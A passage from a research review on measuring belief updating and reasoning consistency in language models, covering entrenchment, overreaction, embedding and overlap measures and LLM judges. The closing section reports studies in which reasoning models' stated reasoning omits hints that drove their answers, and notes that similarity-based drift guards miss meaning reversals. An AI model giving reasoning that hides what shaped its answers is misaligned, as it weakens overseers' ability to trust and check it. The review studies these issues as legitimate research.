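The slope M is the Martingale Score. If changes are unpredictable, they are uncorrelated with the prior, so M is zero. A positive M means high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones. With M = 0.1, a belief of 0.8 changes by 0.06 more, on average, than a belief of 0.2. A negative M means beliefs tend to move back toward the middle, as they would if a model had overreacted earlier.

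The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models answered forecasting questions, debated opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and judged whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. They either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or argued against a copy of themselves. Some received no special instructions, some a prompt to question their own opinion, and others a prompt to argue only for what they already believed.

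He and colleagues had a separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and give a probability after each step, rather than asking the models for their own probabilities. The score therefore measures expressed beliefs. No new evidence arrived between steps in this experiment, so the changes came from the model's own reasoning.

| Chain-of-thought questions | Mean score per step | Settings with a positive score |
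|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 |
| Opinions on values | 0.103 | 18 of 18 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | 15 of 18 |

Scores were positive in 51 of 54 settings. A slope of 0.037 is small for one step, but if it held for ten steps, the gap between two beliefs would grow by about 44%. Beliefs that started at 0.40 and 0.60 would end up about 0.29 apart instead of 0.20.

A third of the settings behind these averages used the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief, so some of the entrenchment was induced deliberately. Without those settings, the forecasting average falls from 0.037 to about 0.025, though all 12 remaining scores are positive. The mean of 0.086 for paper acceptance appears to use absolute values, and counting the three negative scores as negative gives 0.057.

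Those three negative scores all came with the prompt meant to cause entrenchment. This prompt may have made the models so confident at the start that their beliefs had little room to move further. If so, the most entrenched reasoning could get the lowest score.

Debate gave different results. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1 was less prone to entrenchment than the other models, which were similarly prone to it. Scores further from zero tended to go with worse Brier scores, but that doesn't establish what the score measures.

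### What else can change the score?

A uniform shift doesn't affect the slope. If a model raises every forecast by 0.10 as it reasons, its changes are entirely predictable, but the constant in the equation accounts for them and M stays at zero. Reporting the constant as well would reveal the shift.

Noise in the prior pushes the slope down. Suppose a model's belief is steady at 0.60 but the first reading happens to be 0.70. The next reading will probably be lower, which looks like a move back toward the middle. If the noise has variance σ² and the true priors have variance V, a forecaster who updates perfectly gets a score of

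−σ² / (V + σ²)

With a standard deviation of 0.10 for the noise and 0.25 for the priors, this is −0.14. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the effect in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, using a simulated agent that updated perfectly. With noise added to match their data, the agent scored −0.035. They correct for this by using the reading before the prior to estimate the slope, since its noise is independent of the noise in the other two readings. The corrected score was 0.002, with an interval that included zero.

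He and colleagues didn't apply such a correction. Independent noise therefore can't explain their positive scores, and it may have hidden some entrenchment. But their judge gave its probabilities for a whole chain of reasoning in one reply, so its errors may not have been independent.

The judge could also raise the score by mistaking firmer wording for stronger belief, since writers usually word conclusions more firmly than openings. A steady belief of 0.60 would then appear to rise to 0.65 and a steady 0.40 to fall to 0.35, producing a positive slope.

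Showing the judge how the reasoning ends could have the same effect. The judge had instructions to base each probability only on the steps so far, but it received all the steps at once. Suppose two chains of reasoning start at 0.50 and end at 0.70 and 0.30. If the endings influence the judge, it might put the starting beliefs at 0.55 and 0.45. The higher one then rises and the lower one falls, which looks like entrenchment.

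The prompt also asked for the judge's own belief as an independent observer, so a model could express complete certainty while the judge, finding the argument weak, gave 0.60. The score therefore partly measures how persuasive GPT-4o finds the reasoning. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's probabilities with those of two human evaluators, on 20 and 18 problems, and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. These correlations are reassuring about the level of the probabilities, but the score depends on small changes from step to step, and people may share the tendency to read a firm ending as a stronger belief.

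Finally, the slope could be positive without any bias in the reasoning if the model starts with too little confidence. If a model opens at 0.60 for events that its knowledge supports at 0.80, and at 0.40 for events that its knowledge supports at 0.20, careful reasoning should move both probabilities further from 0.50, which would make the slope positive.

### Passing the tests by standing still

A model that gives 0.40 on every date passes both tests. Its forecasts never change, so its Martingale Score, movement and reduction in uncertainty are all zero. It still passes when the outcome is added as the last step, provided that 40% of such events happen, because its average movement is then 0.24, as the formula requires. Detecting that its forecasts did not respond to the news requires a separate standard for how far each forecast should have moved.

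A model's own assessment of the evidence can serve as a standard for how much its probability should change. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) obtained seven models' probabilities that a patient had diabetes, first from part of the patient's record and then from all of it. They also obtained each model's estimates of how likely the added measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used these to calculate what the second probability should have been. If a model starts at 0.30 and considers the added measurements three times as likely with diabetes, the odds should go from 3:7 to 9:7, which is a probability of about 0.56.

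The mean squared difference between the updated and calculated probabilities ranged from 0.06 to 0.25, or a typical gap of about 0.24 to 0.50. For every model except GPT-4o, the updated probability predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first one. The calculated probability was more accurate than the updated one for the same models, so they had useful information about the measurements that they did not use in updating. However, Pal and colleagues required one-character answers, which gave the models no chance to reason.

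### Comparing models with human forecasters

Yuan and colleagues use human forecasters as their standard because news stories don't come with stated probabilities. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each matching a news item with one of 203 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each question had at least 100 human forecasts. The researchers treated a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the preceding week, and chose the one most similar to the comment. In a check of 20 pairs, 90% of the articles were relevant.

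Each model answered once as of the question's opening date, without news, and once as of the article's date, with its title and headline. The researchers compared the model's change, Δp, with the change in the human forecast, Δh. For direction, they classified each change as up, down or still, treating very small changes as still, and counted how often the model matched the humans. For magnitude, they averaged the squared difference:

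MSE = (1/N) × Σ (Δpᵢ − Δhᵢ)²

If the human forecast rises by 0.15 and the model's by 0.05, the direction matches and the squared error is 0.01.

The models were three small versions of DeepSeek R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the ordinary models they were built on. When they stated their confidence, it moved in the same direction as the human forecast in 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing randomly between up, down and no change would match in 33% of cases, so most of the models did worse than chance. Their magnitude errors were 0.023 to 0.027, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.15 to 0.16. Every model was also further from the human forecast after reading the news than before.

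The 8-billion-parameter R1 model matched the human direction nearly 49% of the time, up from 34%, when researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. It seems to have understood the direction of some stories without changing its probability accordingly. But the two larger R1 models strongly favored "still" (no change) in this format, so some matches may reflect caution more than an understanding of the news. Giving these models all the news since the opening date, instead of one item, made their stated probabilities match the human direction slightly less often.

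Yuan and colleagues describe the models as conservative, meaning they update too little. The evidence for this is mixed, because the models also often changed their probabilities when the human forecast stayed the same, especially after reading several stories. The smallest model tended to overreact when asked directly for a direction. A useful baseline would be a model that never updates, whose magnitude error would be the average squared change in the human forecast. The main results don't include this baseline, so it's hard to tell whether the models' updates were better than not updating at all.

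The measurements of size have other weaknesses. The models gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so whole-number answers couldn't show a change smaller than about 0.1. The researchers also rescaled the human forecasts with a formula that never exceeds 0.73, even when the crowd is certain. A rise from 0.55 to 0.70 becomes one of about 0.08. They describe no such rescaling for the models, so the human and model changes aren't on the same scale. This problem affects the results on direction less.

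The crowd is also an imperfect standard. Human forecasters see all the news between a question's opening and a later article, while a model in the main test sees one headline, so a smaller change in the model's probability could be the right response. Human forecasts can also move too much, as Augenblick and Rabin found for individuals, although averaging many people's forecasts should remove some of the excess.

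These results provide little evidence about today's leading models, which are far more capable than the ones tested in EvolveCast, although Gemini 3.8 Flash also under-reacted mildly in the ForecastGym replay.

### Overreaction to laboratory results

Akke and colleagues tested five larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) on tasks in which evidence arrives in rounds. The models had to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions for goals such as making a chemical or designing a protein. In one task, a model chose among ligands, solvents, bases, concentrations and temperatures. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a batch of experiments and then received the results from a table of existing measurements.

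The researchers had GPT-5-mini read each reasoning trace and estimate the probability the model assigned to each option being in the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. They applied the movement test and the Martingale Score, corrected for noise, to six of their seven datasets.

Both tests pointed to overreaction at every step. The models moved more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and their slopes were negative, so high probabilities tended to fall later. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones, as the models replaced their initial views with the data they were given. The beliefs inferred from their choices gave the same result.

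Prior knowledge of chemistry doesn't explain the overreaction, because the models overreacted to a similar degree in three versions of each task. One version gave the real chemical names, another replaced most of them with generic labels, and a third disguised the task as a choice among things such as cars, animals and trees.

Overconfidence may explain part of the overreaction. Measured against which options really were good, the extracted beliefs had Brier scores of about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Akke and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the judge were overconfident. If the judge, GPT-5-mini, turned a tentative preference of 0.4 into 0.7, later evidence would tend to bring the estimate down, and both tests would show overreaction even if the model had updated well. The noise correction removes random errors but not consistent exaggeration like this.

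Searching for the best option also differs from forecasting, because a model may discuss and test an option only because little is known about it, then move on to another. The beliefs inferred from its choices would change each time, even if its opinion about the best option had hardly changed. The judge's estimates should be less affected by this, but they come from the same traces.

### Updating when the odds are known

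Researchers can judge a model's updates more exactly in games and artificial experiments, because they know how much each observation should count. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models repeatedly play a simple game against an opponent with one of two fixed strategies. The prompt described both strategies, and the model had to work out which one the opponent was using.

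Suppose the first type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the second type 40% of the time. Each A then doubles the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. The researchers compare the change in the model's log odds with the correct change. The correlation between the two, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, measures how closely the model's changes follow the correct pattern. A slope of 1 means the changes are the right size, and a lower slope means they are too small.

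The researchers measured the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in two ways. They asked each model directly, and they trained a probe, a simple statistical predictor, to read the opponent's type from the model's internal activity. Early in the game, the probe's readings followed the correct updates much more closely than the stated beliefs did. By round 10, the probe's correlation had fallen below half its initial value. For Llama, the slope started near 1 and then dropped, which means its updates went from about the right size to too small. The stated beliefs also became less accurate over time. In a poker game and a word game with hidden identities, the probe's correlation had halved by the third turn.

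The probe complicates the interpretation because the researchers trained it to find the true answer. It therefore shows what information is available inside the model, which may differ from what determines the model's replies. Late in a game, a correct belief can also be close to 0 or 1, where a tiny error in probability makes a large error in the odds. A probe that can't distinguish 0.99 from 0.999 would appear to stop updating. The decline in stated beliefs suggests that the problem isn't only in the probe, but those beliefs were less accurate from the beginning.

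Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, got much better results from models that could reason before answering. In their ProteinWorld test, a model has to identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to from a series of experiments. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and all the figures needed to work out how likely each result is for each class. Without reasoning, models were far from the correct probabilities after only a few experiments, but recent models with reasoning came close to them however many experiments they were given. Gemma-4-31B identified the right class as accurately as a program that followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

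A harder version required calculations that have no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method needed, but without a way to run code it reported invented results or used crude approximations. Once it could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the right probabilities.

### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | What arrived between readings | Models | Main finding |
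|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The model's own reasoning | Six models from 2024 and 2025 | Entrenchment |
| Yuan and colleagues | News headlines | Six small models | Updates often too small or in the wrong direction |
| Akke and colleagues | Experimental results | Five larger models, most from 2026 | Overreaction |
| Sobotka and colleagues | An opponent's moves | Three open models | Updates that shrink over time |
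| Filbry and colleagues | Results with known odds | Recent models with reasoning | Nearly exact updates in the simpler test |

The same model could show both entrenchment and overreaction. The study by He and colleagues measured how models' opinions change as they think without new evidence, while Akke and colleagues measured how models respond to new data. A model might become more entrenched in its opinion during each reply, then overreact to the next result. The noise problem doesn't reconcile the two studies, because correcting for it would probably raise the scores in the He study, while those in the Akke study stay negative after correction.

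The strength of the evidence may matter too. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Akke and colleagues cite a similar result for language models in card-drawing tasks. If this pattern holds more widely, models would overreact to a few noisy experiments among thousands of possible combinations, which are weak evidence, and make only small updates after a decisive news story. EvolveCast doesn't grade its headlines by strength, so its results can't confirm this.

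Reasoning better explains the difference between the last two rows. Both tasks supplied the information needed to calculate an update, but the probe read the game-playing models before they had written any reasoning. When Filbry and colleagues tested several models with and without reasoning, turning it on removed most of the error. Writing out the counts first also helped in the coin experiment in the first section. But reasoning doesn't guarantee good updates. Akke and colleagues' models also reasoned, but they had to judge for themselves how much a measurement revealed about thousands of untested combinations. News poses the same difficulty, because a report that the central bank's governor sounded worried doesn't state how much more likely the governor is to sound worried before a rate cut.

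Studies also differ in what the model sees from earlier dates. In EvolveCast, the forecasts before and after the news came from separate runs, so part of each change may be random variation. When Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate conversations, in almost every test more than half of the sets of answers broke basic rules of probability. When they asked about the events in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

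The models' age and size could explain some of the remaining differences. DeepSeek R1 showed the least entrenchment in He and colleagues' main comparison and was the only model there trained to reason at length, but they say they did not study such models systematically. None of these five studies tested the same current models on both news and laboratory data, so the effect of the model cannot be separated from the effect of the task.

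## How can the consistency of written reasons be measured?

The central-bank model's third reply kept the forecast at 0.55 but replaced both reasons, so researchers can detect the change only by comparing the reasons. Li, Li and Zhou compared the war accounts by reading them, which is feasible for five models at eleven points in time but not for thousands of replies.

There are four main ways to automate the comparison: measuring the distance between embeddings, counting the reasons that two replies share, looking for contradictions, and asking a language model to judge. The later methods in this list capture more of the meaning but rely more on another model's judgment.

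### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses embeddings to compare the reasoning of several AI agents that moderate online content. The researchers embed each full reasoning trace, then calculate the cosine similarity of every pair:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

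Here a · b multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. Two texts with the same embedding score 1. Many researchers instead report the distance, 1 minus the similarity.

The method takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a reason. It detects changes of subject well, such as when the central-bank model switched from inflation and jobs to politics and the currency. But agents can write very similar traces and still reach opposite conclusions, because they mention the same considerations and apply them differently.

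Embedding similarity is especially unreliable when a small edit reverses a sentence's meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available", which have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a working "drift guard", which checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning and raises an alarm if its similarity to the original falls below 0.60. The guard raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. Its scores were especially misleading for rewrites that weakened an obligation, for example from "must" to "should".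 In a forecast, the equivalent would be a change from "will" to "may".

Frias explains that people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word. Reversals therefore changed the embedding less than full paraphrases did in all 180 comparisons. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the reversals changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings contain information about meaning, but differences in wording can obscure it. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each type.

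Long traces may be even harder to compare with embeddings. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) tested two embedding models on 45 traces, five for each of nine questions. Human annotators confirmed that the five traces for each question were similar. For each trace, the ten nearest traces included only 13.3% of the matching ones with one model and 22.2% with the other. Choosing ten of the other 44 traces at random would find about 23%, so neither model beat chance. All the traces came from one agent system, which may have used similar wording for every question.

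### New words, same program

A large distance can also mislead. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested models on 50 programming problems, changing the wording of each in up to ten steps. In one version, each step replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical term. One problem asks how many segments a text contains, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". There, "characters" became "glyphs", then "phonemes", then "morphemes".

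The researchers embedded the rationales of three reasoning models and measured each one's distance from the rationale for the original problem. They consider a distance above about 0.30 noticeable to a human reader. Just replacing the program's descriptive function name with a neutral one produced a median distance of about 0.24. By the tenth step, a quarter of the rationales were at least 0.35 away.

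More than half of the rationales that drifted by 0.30 or more came with code that still passed the original tests. In the segments problem, every model still split the text at its spaces, whatever the prompt called the characters. Ismailov and Asanova recommend treating drift as "narrative noise" when the explanation changes a lot but the program still does the original job.

There are two reasons for caution. First, a program that passes the original tests fits the original task, but it may also fit the altered one, because some of the altered tasks may have had the same solution. Second, the researchers used a setting that makes word choice partly random and don't report how much two rationales for the same prompt would differ, so some of the 0.24 may be ordinary variation.

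### Overlap of reasons

A more direct method is to list the reasons in each reply and count how many appear in both:

overlap = number of shared reasons / number of different reasons in the two replies together

On date 1, the central-bank model cites falling inflation and a strong job market. On date 2, it cites falling inflation and a weak job market. The two replies share one of three distinct reasons, so their overlap is 1/3. On date 3, it cites political pressure and the currency. The date 2 and date 3 replies share none of their four distinct reasons, so their overlap is 0.

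These numbers are hard to interpret without the evidence. The jobs report explains why the overlap is only 1/3. If the model had ignored the report and repeated its date 1 reasons, the overlap would have been 1. A rule that flagged every overlap below 0.5 would therefore flag the justified revision but not the failure to revise.

A better approach is to decide first which of the old reasons the new evidence affects, and then score the affected and unaffected reasons separately:

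| | Dates 1 to 2 | Dates 2 to 3 | Dates 1 to 2, if the model had ignored the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Weak jobs report | None | Weak jobs report |
| Raw overlap | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaffected reasons kept | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Affected reasons revised | 1 of 1 | None to revise | 0 of 1 |

The last two rows distinguish all three cases, but someone has to decide which reasons the evidence affects, and this isn't always obvious. For example, a weak job market can also slow inflation.

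The result also depends on how finely the reasons are divided. A program that records only topics would list "inflation" and "job market" for each of the first two dates, so the overlap would be 1 even though the model's view of the job market had reversed.

Short rationales also leave things out. Suppose a model always uses the same six considerations but mentions two at random in each reply. Two replies would have no considerations in common 40% of the time, and their average overlap would be only 0.24. The zero overlap between dates 2 and 3 could easily arise this way.

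Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, extend the idea from lists of reasons to sequences. They ask models for advice on questions such as workplace disputes, with and without a stored fact about the user that should make no difference. Another model assigns each reasoning step to one of 11 categories of values, and the researchers compare the resulting sequences. One of their two scores, the drift score, averages the share of steps that must change to turn one sequence into the other and the difference in how often each category appears. If one reply discusses inflation and then jobs, and another discusses jobs and then inflation, the simple overlap is 1. The share of steps that must change is 1, because both positions differ, and the difference in category frequency is 0, so the drift score is 0.5. Whether a new order matters depends on whether the model puts its most important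 reason first.

The study's controls are its best feature. Meaningless additions to the prompt, such as filler words, did not significantly raise the drift. Major life events, such as a bereavement, raised the other score, which aligns the two sequences, by 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% for Qwen3-4B. Facts such as the user's age or disability also caused drift above the noise level in all four models tested. However, when the labelling model labelled identical responses twice, the labels matched only a little over 80% of the time, so a ten-step trace could seem to differ from an identical copy in one or two steps.

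### The same reasons in a different account

Two replies can list the same reasons and still give different accounts. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, had GPT-4.1 reason about patients in medical questions that were identical except for the pronouns. The average similarity of the embedded reasoning was between 0.84 and 0.86. The researchers then read pairs with low similarity, around 0.73, and sorted the differences into four kinds:

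| Kind of difference | In the medical reasoning | In the central-bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor shift | A different symptom or condition becomes decisive | Both replies cite inflation and jobs, but only the second treats jobs as decisive |
| Differential reordering | The steps come in a different order of priority | The second reply puts jobs first |
| Management rationale | A step in diagnosis or treatment appears or disappears | Only one reply recommends waiting for the next jobs report |
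| Tonal shift | The wording becomes more or less assertive | "Will probably cut" becomes "might cut" |

Checking only whether the reasons overlap would miss the first, second and fourth kinds. The factor shift matters most for later updates, because the decisive reason determines which news should move the forecast. Ghosh and colleagues treat tone as a matter of style, but in a forecast a change from "will probably" to "might" could also express a lower probability.

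It isn't clear how many of these differences count as drift. The study only compares responses to different pronouns, so it can't separate the pronouns' effect from random variation or from the effect of any harmless edit, which Yang, Levy and colleagues measured with paraphrases. A patient's sex can also be medical evidence, so some changes may have been justified, such as those in cases that mentioned a history of breast cancer or excess hair growth, where factor shifts were common, or gestational age, where reordering was common. The researchers read only pairs with low similarity, so they would have missed reversals like the one in Frias's drug example.

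### Contradictions between accounts

Researchers can look for reversals directly with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To compare two replies, they would split each into separate claims and test every claim in the first against every claim in the second.

If every contradiction counts as drift, this method gets both cases in the central-bank example wrong. It flags the change from "strong job market" to "weak job market" between dates 1 and 2, which has a good reason. It misses the drift between dates 2 and 3, because omitting an earlier reason doesn't contradict it, and falling inflation, a weak job market, political pressure and currency trouble can all be true at once. The claims also need dates, since a job market can be strong in May and weak in June.

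The number of comparisons adds to the difficulty. Two replies with ten claims each make 100 pairs of claims, so a model that wrongly labels 2% of pairs as contradictory would produce two false contradictions on average, even if the replies agreed completely.

NLI models may also fail on new kinds of text. Frias measured how well an NLI model could distinguish rewrites that broke an instruction's meaning from faithful ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.831 on the first set of texts and 0.533 on a second set written separately. The second score is imprecise because that set had only 40 rewrites. Even so, a measure that works on central-bank forecasts would need a new test before anyone used it on war reporting.

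A general-purpose language model can do the same with whole traces. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash classified sets of three traces as reinforcing, complementary or contradicting. It labelled none of the 180 sets contradicting. The traces may have been compatible, but a model that never detects contradictions would give the same result. Adding a few sets with known contradictions would show whether the model can detect them.

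### Judging coherence within one trace

A language model can also judge a whole account against a rubric, a written set of scoring rules. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o-mini a question, a model's full response and the correct answer, and have it rate the reasoning from 1 to 5 on each of faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. By "faithfulness" they mean internal consistency, not whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer. They convert each rating s to (s − 1)/4 and average the four results, so ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 5 give 0.44.

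The score is "filtered" because it includes only traces in which the model is most confident. The researchers sample 16 traces per problem and estimate the model's confidence in each from the trace's least probable words. They then average the scores of traces from the most confident 10%, because real systems often choose the answer a model is most confident in. Two models that each solved 63.6% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on this score. Some of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces reached the right answer and then repeated themselves at length, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

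The rubric can also penalise a model for correcting itself. In one trace, a model calculated a greatest common factor as 4, then found that it was 12, noticed the conflict and checked again before giving the right answer. The judge gave the trace 2 out of 5 for each of the four qualities. The trace was repetitive and confused, but the model was right to change from 4 to 12. A judge of successive forecasts needs to distinguish a correction like this from drift.

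Three of the four ratings (faithfulness, coherence and utility) also had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, so the judge was in effect giving only two ratings, one for logical quality and one for factual accuracy.

A judge that knows the answer or has read the later steps may be influenced by hindsight, as the Martingale Score's judge may have been. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE). The judge rates one step at a time and sees only the question and the earlier steps. It rates whether the step is relevant to the problem and whether the step follows from what came before.

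Do and colleagues compared CaSE with a judge that saw the whole trace by checking both against mathematics teachers' labels for the same steps. CaSE agreed with the teachers more often overall, but most of the gain came from judging whether steps were correct. For coherence, CaSE helped small judge models more than large ones. On the harder set of problems, the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, agreed with the teachers on 86% of steps with CaSE and 79% when it saw the whole trace. GPT-4o agreed on about 84% either way.

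### Judging accounts from different dates

Because each central-bank reply reads sensibly alone, a judge of accounts from different dates needs more information than a judge of a single trace:

- both replies, along with the evidence state on each date and a list of what is new
- a fixed definition of the event, so that it can notice if "cut" changes its meaning
- an instruction to classify each old claim as kept, revised because of new evidence, or dropped or reversed without explanation
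- an instruction to find the support for each new claim in the new evidence, in the old evidence or in neither.

The judge should not be given the outcome or anything written after the later of the two dates, which applies the principle behind CaSE to whole replies. For dates 2 and 3, the judge would flag that the model dropped falling inflation and the weak job market without explanation. If political pressure was already in the news on date 2, the judge would flag that the model had switched to a different reason drawn from old evidence. If political pressure was not in the evidence for either date, it would flag the claim as unsupported.

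The judge should also be the same on every date. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it rates a model both before and after a change. They cancel out only if they are equally strong both times. If a judge prefers long replies, and a model's replies get longer as evidence accumulates, the judge will give higher ratings even if the model's reasoning hasn't improved.

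### A stability score and its correction

A measure of reasoning can also seem well validated when it isn't. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked three models to judge moral questions in four steps. At each step, a scoring model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and duty-based ethics. The framework with the most points was the dominant one for that step. The researchers combined the results into a consistency score:

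MRC = (stability + (1 − switch rate) + (1 − spread)) / 3

Stability is the share of steps whose dominant framework is the most common one. The switch rate is the share of transitions where the dominant framework changes. The spread, from 0 to 1, measures how evenly the points are divided among the five frameworks. If the dominant frameworks over four steps are duty, character, consequences and duty, stability is 0.5 and the switch rate is 1. With a spread of 0.94, which is typical of their data, the score is 0.19.

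In the first submitted version, the program looked up stability in a dataset that didn't cover every trajectory, and filled many of the gaps with 1.0. As a result, 1,987 of the 3,596 trajectories changed framework but still counted as fully stable. With this error, the trajectory in the example would have scored 0.35 instead of 0.19. A second error mixed up some of the texts that the scoring model rated for coherence. With both errors fixed, the correlation between MRC and those ratings rose from 0.715 to 0.961.

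The correlation is not independent support for MRC, because the scoring model was shown the framework at each step and told to give 80–100 for keeping one framework and 20–50 for switching. MRC uses nearly the same rule, so the correlation shows mainly that the scoring model followed instructions, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

The human ratings give no support either. Three annotators' coherence ratings averaged 81.2 for trajectories that kept one framework, 81.3 for those that switched and returned, and 81.2 for those that switched often. Readers may not find such switches incoherent, but the ratings were also crude. Of the 90 ratings, 35 were exactly 80, and the annotators mostly ignored the printed scale's instruction to mark down switches.

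The scoring model also rated the switches as much less justified than human annotators did. The annotators accepted 94.4% of them, but the scoring model's average for Llama-3.3-70B was only 0.191. That average includes an automatic 1.0 for the 17.7% of trajectories that contained no switch, so the rest must have averaged about 0.02. Some of the switching was a response to the prompt, which told models to consider multiple perspectives in the third step.

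### A minimum validation

Before using a measure of written reasons, researchers should test it on pairs of reasons that don't match. Ghosh and colleagues' average similarity of about 0.85 would be easier to interpret if we knew the score for GPT-4.1's reasoning about two unrelated patients. Unrelated pairs are easy to tell apart, so the test should also include harder ones. Frias sorts pairs by whether the meaning stays the same and whether the wording does, which gives four types. The most revealing are a reversal of meaning that keeps most of the words and a paraphrase that replaces them. A measure of meaning should rate the paraphrase as closer to the original than the reversal.

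The second requirement is ratings from people who don't know the measure's scores or the rule behind them. In a study by Pathak and colleagues, ten annotators rated 500 traces without seeing the judge's scores, and 78% of their ratings were within one point of the judge's. That figure overstates the agreement, because two people choosing at random from a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. Only one person rated each trace, so the study can't show how often people agree with each other.

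In *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked 1,000 traces for factual errors and for contradictions with the data, the context or the answer. They agreed on 96.6% of the traces. But nearly all the traces passed, and if each reviewer had passed 95% at random, they would still have agreed about 90% of the time. A test set for drift therefore needs plenty of bad examples. Its raters also need to see both replies and the new evidence to judge whether the evidence explains each change.

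The third requirement is a noise baseline. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items twice a day in the weeks before the US midterm elections, then compared the differences between days with the difference between two runs on the same day. For presidential actions, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, so random variation between runs doesn't explain all of the change from day to day.

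An analyst can apply the overlap measure to the reasons in repeated replies from the central-bank model. Ten replies on each date give 45 pairs within date 2 and 100 pairs between dates 2 and 3. If the average overlap is 0.24 within date 2 and 0.22 between the dates, the reasons have hardly changed, and the zero in the original comparison was due to chance. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.05, the reasons have drifted.

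## Do the stated reasons change when the answer changes?

The measures in the previous section compare the model's stated reasons, which may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Suppose the central-bank model always cites a weak job market but takes its forecast from a betting price in one of its articles. Its reasons would get the highest possible overlap score even as its forecast moved with the price. Steady reasons are evidence of steady judgment only if they are faithful, meaning they reflect what produced the answer.

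*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three requirements. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The reasoning in the betting example is incomplete because it leaves out the price.

In the best-known test for such omissions, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a note that a professor favors option A, and check whether a model that switches to A mentions the hint. According to earlier work reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test stops working as models improve, because the newest models rarely switch to the hinted answer, which leaves few cases to check.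 They note that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Faithfulness also depends on the task. Studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggest that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to find the answer, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on one. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* measures this by cutting off a trace after each sentence and forcing the model to answer. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the trace on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens (words or parts of words). Some of that text may help the model check its answer, since simple rules for stopping early lowered accuracy by about 2%.

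### Opposite answers with similar reasoning

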